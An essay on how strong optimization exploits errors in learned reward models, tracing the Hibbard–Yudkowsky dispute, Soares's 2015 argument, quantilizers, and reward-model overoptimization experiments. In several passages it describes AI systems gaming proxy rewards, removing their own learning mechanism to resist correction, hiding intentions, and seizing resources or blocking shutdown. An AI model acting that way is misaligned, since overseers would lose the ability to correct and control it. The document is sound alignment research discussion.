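# When Strong Optimization Exploits Errors in Learned Models of Value

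## Hibbard's proposal to reward machines for human happiness, and the dispute over it

Value learning means teaching a machine what people want through examples instead of written rules. In its simplest version, a program learns a scoring function from cases that people have labelled good or bad, and a second system searches for actions whose results score highly. Writers on AI safety have worried about combining the two since the early 2000s, because the scoring function will contain mistakes and a strong enough search for the highest score may settle on one of them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, made this argument in "The Value Learning Problem" (2015). It goes back to a dispute over a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

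People who discuss the worry often fail to separate the claims that learned values contain errors, that optimization finds those errors, and that the result is a catastrophe. Learned values could contain errors that optimization doesn't find, and optimization could find errors without causing a catastrophe.

### Accuracy and the highest score

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into categories. In supervised learning, a program adjusts the function until its outputs match the labels that people have attached to a set of examples. A classifier of outcomes labels or scores states of the world as good or bad. The training distribution is the range of cases the examples came from, along with how often each kind occurs. Engineers usually test the classifier on labelled examples they held back from training. A good result is evidence about how it will perform on further cases from the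 same distribution, but much weaker evidence about cases from anywhere else. A change from one distribution to another is called distribution shift.

People have long illustrated this with a story about tanks. In the version in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008), US Army researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of the photographs, and it classified the other half perfectly. The Pentagon ran its own tests and found the network no better than chance. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

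The events in the tank story probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story, finds no primary source, and the versions differ on the decade, the tanks, the number of photographs and what the network had picked up (clouds, shadows or the way the film was developed). The story most likely began with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s about a network that detected tanks, and suggesting that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have confirmed his guess. The talk may have been about work that Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published in 1964, and their group's image processing removed absolute brightness anyway. Yudkowsky himself warned that the story might not be fact. The kind of error it describes is real, though,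 and the essay recommends using documented examples instead.

Even if it were true, the tank story would cover only half of the worry, because the Pentagon showed the network new photographs but nobody searched for the one it would score highest. Suppose the true values of a thousand outcomes run from 0 to 10, and a classifier scores 999 of them correctly but gives one worthless outcome a 12. Anyone who checks outcomes at random will find the classifier right 99.9 percent of the time. A system that picks the highest-scoring outcome of the whole thousand will get the worthless one every time, but if it picks from only ten outcomes drawn at random, it will get the worthless one once in a hundred tries.

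The learned score in this example is a proxy, which the system maximizes in place of what people want. Optimization pressure is how hard the system searches for high scores. The example was chosen to show the damage this can do. A classifier that erred only by scoring things too low would not cause such damage, so the outcome depends on the kind of errors the classifier makes and how far the search reaches.

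### The proposal of 2001

Hibbard set out his idea in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a short column in the magazine *Computer Graphics*. He began by rejecting Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the fictional rules that forbid a robot to harm people. He wrote that laws are ambiguous and take judgment to apply, and he did not like the thought of a super-intelligent lawyer searching them for loopholes. He thought learned values would avoid this. Learning in animals depends on basic values, such as eating and avoiding pain, which reinforce some behaviours and discourage others. A learning machine would therefore need values too, and its designers could choose them.

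Under Hibbard's proposal, engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce a machine's behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it. The complex machines would also learn to predict future happiness and measures such as health and wealth, and those predictions would count as values too. In present terms, this is reinforcement learning (training by reward) with a learned recognizer supplying the reward.

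Hibbard did warn in the same column against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He thought a mother's love for her children was a better model, because she values each child and puts her effort where a child needs it. The column gives no formula for this kind of care, and the design still depends on a recognizer that a machine can score well on in more than one way.

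### Mannequins and smiley-faces

The dispute began on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. In May 2003, Hibbard accused the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) of ignoring the political side of safe AI in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003). Yudkowsky, who worked there, challenged him to name one enforceable regulation that would help. On 29 May, Hibbard replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) with a draft regulation requiring any learning machine above a certain speed (he guessed 10^15 operations per second) to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. An algorithm that behaviour experts had trained on faces, voices and body language would judge that happiness.

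Yudkowsky replied the same day that "euphoride", an imagined drug that causes bliss, would satisfy such an algorithm, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins. He added that the machine would seem to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins.

Hibbard replied on 30 May 2003, under the same subject line, that this described a stimulus-response loop and had nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent mind, he argued, builds a model of the world and uses it to predict the long-term effects of its actions. Its model would connect happiness with family, food, freedom and a meaningful vocation, much as a baby's simple responses to warmth and milk grow into a rich love for its mother. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him most, but that it had never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

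This is a reasonable account of how people come to care about things, but it assumes the step that Yudkowsky disputed. The world model in Hibbard's design predicts what will bring reward. If mannequins set off the recognizer, a more accurate model will be better at predicting that they do. The baby's case shows that a simple reward can grow into a rich attachment in a human brain. Neither man had evidence on whether the same would happen in a machine.

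In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection published in 2008. He quoted the 2001 column and put the objection in the form that became famous. He asked whether the network would put a tiny picture of a smiley-face in the same category as a smiling human and, if so, whether a superintelligence with that network for its values would tile the galaxy with molecular smiley-faces.

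Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, complained that the chapter tied him to the Army's neural network, which he had never proposed to use, and to a poor implementation of his idea. He wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, recognizers of human expressions would be more accurate than people are, and no tiny picture would fool them. He also pointed to a 2004 revision, in which the recognizer would keep learning from agreement among the people it currently recognized. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, went further and accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming a machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley-face from a human face.

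Yudkowsky (2006), answering on the mailing list, said that Hibbard was imagining a machine that reviews its code and rejects it if it does the wrong thing, when in fact the machine is the code. He argued that even a tank classifier the size of a galaxy would have learned to detect the weather instead of tanks if it were trained on the same photographs. Early on, the machine cannot make molecular smiley-faces, so nobody can label one "not a smile". By the time it can make them, its programmers' frowns are outweighed by the number of smiley-faces.

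### What the labels leave open

*Magical Categories* develops this answer with an example. Yudkowsky imagines a first dataset with three smiles labelled positive, and some frowns, some cats, a boat and a car labelled negative. A second, unlabelled dataset contains another smile, more frowns and cats, some galaxies and nanofactories, and two molecular smiley-faces. A rule that counts the molecular smiley-faces as smiles and a rule that does not can both fit every label in the first dataset, so the labels give no basis for choosing between them.

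He supports this by counting the possible concepts. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept here is any way of dividing those images into positive and negative, which makes 2^(2^65,536) concepts. Each label settles one image, so after *n* labels on different images, 2^(2^65,536 − *n*) concepts still fit. Any number of labels that people could supply would barely reduce that exponent. The learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalize in some ways and not in others, determines which of the remaining concepts it learns.

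The count shows that labels alone are not enough to identify the right concept, but not that a real network's bias will lead it to a wrong one. Most of the concepts counted are patternless divisions that no practical learner would ever arrive at. Yudkowsky therefore needs a second argument for why this particular boundary should be hard to find. He says that people draw the line around "smile" or "good" partly by using values that played no role in the earlier examples. His illustration is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long public dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case had no influence on the labels.

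In the essay, Yudkowsky also objects to the choice of smiles as the thing to maximize, even if the machine recognizes them perfectly. He thinks that a machine that counted exactly the human expressions Hibbard would call smiles would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. He similarly complains that under the 2004 revision, a machine that learns from people's agreement could mass-produce things that resemble people agreeing.

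Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made Hibbard's case in the comments better than Hibbard had. He agreed that happy faces were too shallow a goal. But he thought intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligence might fill the world with happy faces if that were its goal, but not because it confused faces with happy people. "It's not that stupid," he wrote. Yudkowsky replied that telling the two apart had never been the issue. A superintelligence would know that a molecular smiley-face is an unusual case, but this does not settle whether the case is positive or negative, just as noticing that a smiling person has a badly burned face does not settle whether the smile counts.

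This refutes the charge of contradiction. In Hibbard's design, the machine distinguishes things using its model of the world, but its goal is set by a recognizer that engineers trained earlier and wired in. The model can keep improving without correcting the recognizer. This argument does not refute Hibbard's other claim, that engineers could train a recognizer good enough to get the odd cases right.

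### What Hibbard conceded

In September 2012, Hibbard withdrew the proposal in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012). By 2008 he had replaced happiness with "long-term life satisfaction", but he now accepted that a machine rewarded for this would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited the general problem to Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, who had written on the theory of rational agents. He still rejected the claim about smiley-faces. He said that he had already explained the error in it, and that his admission of the true error made the claim moot.

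In a footnote to his 2015 paper, which borrows Hibbard's example, Soares says only that Hibbard acknowledged the flaw. What Hibbard accepted is much closer to the drug, the other half of Yudkowsky's 2003 message, though a reader could easily take the footnote to mean the smiley-faces. The two failures differ in that a machine that produces smiley-faces has exploited a mistake in its recognizer, whereas a machine that edits people until they are content may have a recognizer that identifies their contentment correctly.

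Hibbard's replacement proposal, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), uses two agents. The first learns a model of the world, including each person's values, without acting. The second acts on that model. It scores each future by the values that people hold when it starts work, because if it used the values they would hold in that future, it could gain by changing them. In his notation, Hibbard replaces *u_d(z′)(h_d(z′))*, which applies person *d*'s later values to *d*'s later life, with *u_d(z₀)(h_d(z′))*, which takes the values from the earlier state *z₀*. He fixes the list of people whose values count in the same way, so that the agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please.

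Under this rule, the agent no longer gains by rewriting people's values. But it gets *u_d* by letting a simulated person explore a simulated future for a short time and asking them to rate it between 0 and 1. That rating is also a learned score, and the agent searches for the futures that maximize it. A future that looked very good on a short visit would score highly even if it were bad to live in.

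### The return of the dispute in 2022

Ten years later, deep learning had changed what people could say about recognition. Katja Grace's 2022 essay for AI Impacts, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes gaps in the usual argument that advanced AI threatens human existence. One passage answers Yudkowsky's thesis that value is fragile, according to which the future may consist of one perfect moment repeated forever if a machine's goals omit a single component such as boredom. Grace replies that people leave out whole components when they write human values down from memory, as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose. A network trained on data makes smaller mistakes. Almost none of the computer-generated portraits on the website This Person Does Not Exist look anatomically odd, though she did once see a face of neon green goo. If a machine learned her values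 as well as these networks learn faces, she thinks it might carry them out better than she does.

She adds that people's values also differ, so some difference between a machine's values and one's own must be tolerable. The question is how much, and she could not think of a slight error in a machine's values that would clearly be disastrous.

Soares answered that he would be impressed when the *most* face-like image looked human. Participants then disputed what "most face-like" means. The website's portraits come from a generator network that turns random numbers into images. During training, a second network, the discriminator, scores how real those images look. One participant set the random numbers to zero, the generator's most probable input, and got an ordinary human face. Others objected that this was the wrong test. A system that pursues a learned goal resembles someone who fixes the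 discriminator and searches all possible images for the one it scores highest. Such searches tend to produce bizarre pictures, which is why people who want realistic faces do not generate them that way.

I think the objection is right about Grace's analogy, since a portrait generator produces typical faces and nothing in it looks for the extreme.

A planner might not have to search without restraint. Some participants proposed building planners like image generators, which would use a learned model of plausible futures and steer toward the good ones. Their opponents replied that this gains safety by favoring typical futures, and that most very good futures would look strange to us now. One opponent predicted that an image model trained on everything except faces, then steered toward faces by a classifier, would produce nightmarish images, but nobody reported testing this.

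Labels for values are also less reliable than labels for faces, because people are extremely good at recognizing faces and much worse at recognizing good worlds. Even a network that copied their judgments perfectly would give high ratings to awful things that looked wonderful to them, and a strong search could find those cases as easily as it finds a network's own mistakes.

Today's language models further support Hibbard's side of the argument about recognition. They answer no when asked whether a galaxy of molecular smiley-faces would be a happy one, and they can explain why. That answer is weak evidence, because people have discussed the example online since 2006 and the models learn from such text. Their sensible judgments on moral cases that nobody has written about are stronger evidence against the pessimism of 2008 about teaching a machine categories like "good".

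A separate doubt is whether such a model holds the values it can describe. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a 2024 dialogue, one character insists that predicting the behaviour of nice people is different from being nice. The other asks why that reasoning wouldn't also imply that a model that predicts the answers to arithmetic problems does no arithmetic. But Hibbard's design only needs the recognizer's scores to stay right under pressure from a more capable system searching for whatever scores highest, whether or not the recognizer cares about anything. Asking a model to judge a case that a person thought up applies almost none of that pressure. Researchers began to apply it deliberately once they had reward models, which are networks trained on human comparisons to score an AI system's outputs.

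## Soares's argument of 2015 and the remedies proposed with it

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, turned the objection to Hibbard's proposal into a general argument about optimization, before researchers had reward models to test it on. A workshop on AI ethics accepted a revised version in 2016, according to an update to *New report*, the MIRI post that announced the paper. The quotations below come from the 2015 text. The revision also contains the part of the argument about gaps in the training examples, since *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a MIRI research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, cites the 2016 version for it.

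Soares begins with a machine whose goal is to cure cancer without harming the patient. That goal does not rule out stealing resources, kidnapping test subjects or damaging the biosphere to build robotic laboratories. A clever enough machine might understand that nobody wanted this and do it anyway. Soares compares this to people knowing that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction without concluding that contraceptives are abhorrent.

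His next example is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal to create curiosity by rewarding a machine for finding new regularities in its observations. Such a machine could score very well by building devices that encrypt regular data, watching their apparently random output and then revealing the key. Soares calls this the problem of unforeseen maximums. The goal fits the typical case, scientific discovery, but an odd case that its designer never pictured scores highest.

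### Number, size and moral worth

For Hibbard's design, Soares imagines a space of outcomes with three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that look happy, their average size and their average moral worth. Almost everything people have experienced lies in a small region of this space, where such objects are about two metres tall and matter morally. Counting happy-looking objects is a good way to count happy people within that region, but outside it the count is highest when the objects are small, and the smallest objects that can imitate a smile have little moral worth.

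Suppose, for illustration, that a machine has 70,000 kilograms of matter, enough for 1,000 people of 70 kilograms each or 70 million figures of one gram each. If the recognizer gives a point to anything that looks happy, the people score 1,000 and the figures score 70 million. Training the recognizer to mark the figures down might not help, because at a thousandth of a point each they would still score 70,000. The people score higher only if each figure scores less than 1/70,000 of what a person scores.

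This result depends on the machine maximizing the total score. If it maximized the average instead, making the figures small and numerous would not raise its score, but it would then search for whatever single face scores highest.

### The comparison with linear programming

Soares explains the pull toward extremes by comparing it with linear programming, which maximizes a weighted sum under limits on other weighted sums. With two variables, the permitted combinations form a polygon, and if there is a maximum, at least one corner reaches it.

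Suppose the imaginary 70,000 kilograms of matter can be made into *p* people and *f* figures. Then 70*p* + 0.001*f* ≤ 70,000, and neither number can be negative. The permitted combinations form a triangle with corners at nothing, 1,000 people and 70 million figures. If each person scores one point and each figure scores *w* points, the total is *p* + *wf*. The best choice is all figures when *w* is slightly above 1/70,000 and all people when it is slightly below. No mixture scores higher than both of these corners, so a tiny change in the recognizer can switch the solution from all people to all figures.

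Most real goals are not linear, so the theorem is only an analogy for them. In the discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, also titled *The Value Learning Problem*, a reader pointed out that Soares had written "tends to" both for the theorem, which always holds, and for a much weaker claim about goals in general. Soares reworded the passage to call the linear case a theorem and to argue that "for intuitively similar reasons" the best solution to a goal tends to lie on a corner, edge or face of the space of possibilities.

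Soares supports his argument with a remark by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimizing a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is bad if people care about one of those variables.

The word "often" matters, because an optimizer gains nothing by changing a variable that has no effect on its score. In the example, the machine makes the figures small because smaller figures leave matter for more of them. It would gain nothing by painting them blue. Some omitted variables improve along with the counted ones. If healthy people smiled more and nothing else could smile, a machine that counted smiles would improve people's health. The argument therefore holds only when the neglected thing uses up something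 that could have gone toward the score. Soares doesn't show that most things people value do this, though it is a natural guess, since so many of them take matter, energy or time.

An objective that levels off also weakens the pull. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, imagines an AI that can make 10 widgets by conventional methods, 15 by efficient ones, or 10^60 by taking over the world. If its goal is to make exactly 15, efficient methods seem to be enough. But suppose its reward is −(*v* − 15)², where *v* is the number of widgets, and that chance events disturb production. The expected reward is then

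−Var(*v*) − (E[*v*] − 15)².

Efficient methods bring the second term to zero. The AI can still gain by making the variance unusually low, for example by seizing its supply chains and removing anyone who might interfere.

The formula shows that the incentive exists, but it may be small. If ordinary production has a variance of 1, perfect control gains one point. A failed takeover that ended production would lose 225 points, so the attempt would lower the expected score if it had more than a 1 in 225 chance of failing that way. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, a later proposal based on a similar effect, recommends training AI systems to value extra resources less and less, so that they would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. A misaligned system of this kind might accept a modest payment instead of gambling on a rebellion, though it would have less reason to accept if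 the rebellion were almost certain to succeed.

Another essay, *AGI is likely to be cautious*, objects that Russell's claim assumes a fully known environment. In textbook problems, an optimizer can set its variables to any value. A real agent cannot undo many of its actions and does not know all the ways they could backfire, so it may avoid irreversible steps until it has learned more. Commenters replied that learning more could take a large share of the Earth's resources, for example to build a better telescope, and that the agent would want to prevent anyone from switching it off in the meantime. The essay also argues that caution is unlikely to save humanity, since a machine could store human DNA and treat our elimination as reversible.

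### Patching the goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of failure perverse instantiation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, meaning that a goal is satisfied as specified but in a way that defeats what people intended. Soares stresses that the machine has not deliberately misinterpreted anything, because its goal contains no information about size or moral worth.

Many people respond by patching the goal. If the machine would build animatronics, they require that the emotions come from real humans, and if it would then drug those humans, they forbid drugs. Soares answers that each rule closes one route to a high count, but the machine is still maximizing the count and will take the nearest route left open, such as directly manipulating the pleasure centres of people's brains. He thinks it would be imprudent to build such a machine even if its designers expected its search to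 find nothing.

Patching works in some settings. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, notes that designers can sometimes use a program's exploits to find and repair errors in a reward function or a simulated physics model. A failed simulation does little harm, and they can run it again. Soares's objection is strongest where the first serious failure would do too much damage, or where the system would hide its intentions until it could no longer be stopped.

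*Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (Sotala, 2015) discusses a different reply from the critic Loosemore, who argues that an AI that misread its goals so badly would ignore so much context that it would have failed far simpler tests. For example, it would write a sonnet when told to put a red block on a green one. Sotala agrees that many standard thought experiments are misleading in this respect. The reply works well against stories about a machine that takes spoken instructions absurdly literally, but Hibbard's machine could understand all of those instructions and still take its goal from the recognizer.

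Soares cites an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell published in 2002 to show that even simple optimizers find solutions nobody thought of. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best-scoring designs, to develop an oscillating circuit. Soares writes that the algorithm would have produced a standalone oscillator in a simulation containing only the features people thought relevant. On real hardware, it turned the circuit tracks on its motherboard into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

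The radio example is good evidence that optimization finds gaps in a specification, but it is not evidence about learned goals, and the radio did no damage. To connect a flawed goal to catastrophe, Soares relies on Yudkowsky's thesis that value is fragile, but he says that arguing for it is beyond the scope of his paper.

### Unforeseen inductions

Nobody can write a rule by hand that reliably picks out cats in a video, but engineers can train a program to do it. Soares asks whether people could teach values the same way. He imagines a training set in which operators give high ratings to real cases of happy people and low ratings to real cases of pointless suffering. The simplest generalization may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable. A few animatronic figures labelled as worthless would correct this, but he finds it entirely plausible that nobody would think to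 include them. He compares the error to the one in the tank story and calls such errors unforeseen inductions.

Like Yudkowsky's molecular smiley-faces, the example shows only that such an error is possible, but it also illustrates why adding labels has the same problem as adding patches. Each label covers a case that someone has thought of, and a strong search looks through all the others. Tests have the same weakness, since people who overlooked a dimension when choosing the training examples will probably overlook it again when choosing the tests.

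The machine may also resist correction. Suppose it gives high ratings to worlds full of animatronics and predicts that more training data would lower those ratings. More data would then lead to fewer animatronics, which is a bad outcome by its current ratings, so it may remove its own learning mechanism. Soares wanted machines to be corrigible, meaning they would have no incentive to do this, but he knew of no complete proposal for building one.

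Even correct labels can stop working when the machine's model of the world improves. Soares imagines programmers who teach a machine to make diamond. They label outcomes with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The machine later adopts a physics of protons, neutrons and electrons, in which atoms are no longer basic objects. Its classifier gives every outcome the same rating if it finds no carbon atoms in the new model.

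### Asking the operators

Soares proposes ambiguity identification as a remedy for gaps in the examples. The system would look for dimensions that might matter and on which it has no training data, then ask its operators about them. But he notes that the system might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and ask whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers had lost interest. It is obvious to a person that brains matter more than wind patterns, but that judgment is part of what the system is supposed to learn.

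Soares suggests that a system with a good model of people could work out which questions they care about. Language models now have this kind of knowledge and could easily tell that questions about brains matter more to people than questions about breezes. This knowledge helps less with a dimension that neither the people nor the model has thought of. Soares also warns that a system which rates outcomes by its model of the operator may gain by changing the operator's preferences, the problem that Hibbard conceded in 2012.

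Taylor and colleagues looked for existing methods that solved part of the problem. The closest was "Knows What It Knows" learning, which keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and answers only when they all give the same answer. One hypothesis might be that happy humans are good and another that happy-looking objects are good. These give different answers for an animatronic figure, so the system would ask a person. Under certain conditions, this method asks a limited number of questions and makes no critical errors. But researchers had efficient algorithms only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantee fails if the correct hypothesis is not in the set.

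Most other methods assumed that the cases a system encounters in use resemble its training examples. A system that searches for high scores breaks this assumption by choosing its own cases. Taylor and colleagues also considered a method whose answers include the correct label about 95 percent of the time, but rejected it because even one error might be unacceptable.

### Conservative concepts and mild optimization

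In a footnote, Soares asks why one shouldn't build a "limited optimization" system that pushes less hard in whatever direction it moves. He calls this idea promising but beyond the scope of his paper. The 2016 agenda discusses two forms of it.

Conservative concepts are meant to keep a system near ordinary examples. Taylor and colleagues imagine showing a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make a screwdriver. The simplest concept that fits these examples might include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to make. The narrowest would include only the 10,000 originals, which the system cannot copy exactly. They propose a concept between these two, so that the system makes a fairly average screwdriver.

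Nobody had a reliable way to learn a conservative concept. If a system produces the object that its classifier labels a screwdriver with the most confidence, that object tends to be a strange edge case. Training the classifier on correctly labelled edge cases still leaves others. A second network could be trained to distinguish the new objects from the originals, but it might reject every good screwdriver because the system lacked the exact shade of paint used on the originals. A conservative concept can also exclude good but unusual outcomes along with the bad ones, which is a drawback when people want something new.

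Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without trying too hard. The obvious version is satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9 percent probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and that plan would pass because the threshold rules out only plans that achieve too little.

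### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, the lead author of the agenda, had already proposed a version of mild optimization with a mathematical guarantee. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative weights. With *q* = 1, it imitates the person. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes more like a maximizer restricted to actions the person might take.

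The guarantee takes one step to prove. If an action has probability *D*(*a*) in the base distribution, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. Suppose each action also has a hidden cost *c*(*a*), which the score ignores and which is never negative. Then

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the base distribution.

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer that chooses from the top 1 percent of actions causes, on average, at most 100 times as much harm as following the base distribution. If ordinary actions cause some disaster 1 time in 10,000, the quantilizer causes it at most 1 time in 100. This limit holds even if the designers don't know which actions are dangerous.

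In the earlier example of a classifier that overrates one worthless outcome in 1,000, a quantilizer that draws at random from the top ten picks that outcome once in ten tries on average. A random choice from all 1,000 picks it once in 1,000 tries, so the quantilizer makes it 100 times more likely, the most the bound allows.

That is still a high rate of failure, and the bound is reassuring only if the base distribution is very safe. Taylor and colleagues see the main problem as finding a distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top 1 percent is likely to solve the task. If people would find a solution once in a million tries, *q* must be around one in a million, and the bound then permits a million times the harm expected from the base distribution. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, a risk of 1 in 100 per decision grows to about 63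 percent over 100 independent decisions.

Carey examines what else the guarantee assumes. He splits the true reward into a part the designers wrote down and a hidden part they left out. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the hidden part can be very bad but has a limit on how good it can be. If the hidden part is unlimited in both directions, only pure imitation has a guarantee. His LessWrong essay *When to use quantilization* suggests that fully general, autonomous tasks belong in this last category, because their actions have complex effects far into the future.

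He also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, giving each system a flawed score and recordings of people performing the task. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a system that maximized the score leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. Quantilizers beat the maximizers on the true reward in all three environments. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with *q* at 1 percent did substantially better with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the pinball game and in a driving task. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball game, so a worst-case guarantee is evidently of little use in predicting which method will do best in an ordinary case.

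Few people have tried to build quantilizers for harder tasks. LessWrong's *Quantilization* entry calls them more a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a reply to a reader in Forethought's newsletter describes training one as an open problem.

Developers of language models use a related restraint. During training they penalize a model for moving too far from a trusted starting model, as measured by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty may not reliably control an advanced agent if the starting model is only a learned prediction of what a trusted person would do. A predictor that has never seen a situation may give some probability to actions the person would never take. Quantilizers have the same weakness when their base distribution is learned. If a person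 would take a disastrous action once in ten million tries but the predictor gives it a probability of one in 10,000, a quantilizer with *q* at 1 percent may take it once in 100 tries.

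## Experiments on optimizing learned rewards, 2018 to 2026

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. For example, a system might pick answers to questions by their length because longer answers tend to be better.

- Regressional: length tracks quality only roughly, so the longest answers are on average not as good as their length suggests.
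- Extremal: longer was better among answers of one to three paragraphs, but a forty-page answer is worse than a short one.
- Causal: well-informed people write answers that are both longer and better, but padding an answer adds length without adding information.
- Adversarial: someone with a product to sell learns that the system picks long answers, and pads an advertisement.

Soares's worry is about extremal failure, since his tiny happy-looking figures lie far outside the range of the training examples. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the system's behaviour changes sharply as it is scaled up.

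Ordinary noise would not have this effect. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality *X* plus independent noise *Z*, and that both follow normal distributions with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score *c*, the average true quality is then

*c* × Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)).

If quality and noise have equal variances, quality rises by one point on average for every two points of proxy score, so it keeps rising as long as the proxy score does. If quality falls instead, either the noise has a very different distribution or there is another kind of error.

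### A large model in place of people

Measuring small differences in the quality of answers takes many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

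They applied optimization pressure in two ways. In best-of-*n*, a language model writes *n* answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Like a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*, this makes no answer more than *n* times as likely as before. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. They used KL divergence to measure how far each method had moved from the original model. For best-of-*n*, this is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, with natural logarithms.

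The gold reward rose at first and then fell while the proxy score went on rising, a pattern known as overoptimization. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and the original model's gold reward counts as zero, these formulas fit the results:

best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Best-of-*n* needs enormous numbers of answers to get far past the peak in gold reward. For example, with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the best-of-*n* formula, the gold reward peaks at *d* = 2, where the system chooses from about 147 answers. It returns to zero at *d* = 4, where the system chooses from about 24 million.

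Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well. This is much better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they had already seen.

Larger proxies did better. For reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same at every size while β shrank, so the decline became gentler. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to extremal errors and interpret its decrease as a sign that robustness improves steadily with size. More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times gave no improvement, but using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially.

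A language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion. The larger model started out better and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is some evidence against assuming that a more capable system will automatically find more errors, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

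Developers use a KL penalty to restrain optimization, but at any given KL divergence, training with the penalty reached the same gold reward as training without it. The penalty only made the model converge sooner, much like stopping training early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping early avoids the decline in gold reward, but developers need to know when gold reward peaks, and they can't tell that from the proxy score.

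KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning had a far larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* at the same gold reward. Plotting gold reward against proxy score instead made the two methods look much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Collecting new comparisons during training might postpone the decline in gold reward. Suppose developers split the training into *k* equal rounds and train a new reward model on new comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the rounds' distances sum to *d*, the formula for reinforcement learning gives an extra gold reward of β*d* log *k*. Gao and colleagues derived this but did not test it.

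### How much more data would help

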